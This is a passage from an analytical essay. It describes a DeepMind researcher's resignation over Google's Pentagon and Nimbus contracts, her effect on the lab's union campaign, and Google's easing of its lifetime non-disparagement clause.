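Liguori supported the DeepMind union drive but still left the lab. She joined in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She has since called that project "building the nice face of the devil" (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). While on maternity leave, she read about the war in Gaza and Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel.

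When she returned in August 2025, she first tried speaking up inside the company. She wrote to her immediate colleagues urging them to act, and asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then shared news articles on internal channels, and says that the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a rule against aggressive language. In April 2026 she signed the letter against classified work, but Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway. Biddle reported that she stopped working the next day by using up her sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October.

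Liguori told Breese that she still saw value in fighting from the inside but the mental toll had become too great. Several other former lab staff describe similar experiences. 不懂经, summarising New York magazine's interviews with eight of them, reports complaints that leaders listened carefully, promised change and then did nothing. A union might have kept her if it had existed in 2025 and had been able to force a discussion of Nimbus. She left about three weeks before the unions applied to the tribunal, so the campaign lost her vote and her daily conversations with colleagues.

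Leaving allowed Liguori to speak publicly without fear of dismissal. In a BBC interview that ifeng summarised, she said that people at Google were afraid of retaliation and of damaging their careers. Google replied that it has channels where employees can safely raise concerns and strict rules against retaliation. Liguori had always been prepared for Google to dismiss her, but she told Breese that the risk of a lawsuit was "different". Resigning had not removed that risk, because DeepMind's lifetime ban on disparagement still applied after she left.

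Google began to relax the clause within about two weeks of her taking that risk. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that DeepMind staff were challenging the clause and that Google would ease it for new hires. The same week, according to Breese, a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce it against people who criticise Google after leaving. Liguori told Steinhorn that she had found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive clause. Anthropic had already dropped its own non-disparagement terms, which it once included in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, according to a company statement posted on *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*.

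Liguori achieved more on this point by leaving than her colleagues had by staying, but some of them were still there to take up the complaint, as Coxon's colleagues did at Anthropic. No resignation, including hers, has changed Google's position on the military contracts. *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director left over the Pentagon deal in June. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, followed in early October and told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. These departures show that some people leave over military work, but they are far too few to show that DeepMind's remaining staff have become more comfortable with it.

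Google's promise not to enforce the clause could lead more people to leave. The promise reportedly protects former employees who criticise the company but not current ones, so an engineer who wants to speak publicly now runs less risk if she resigns first. The unions could ask Google to let current staff criticise its contracts publicly, within limits that protect real secrets. Someone in Liguori's position could then speak out and still vote in the ballot.
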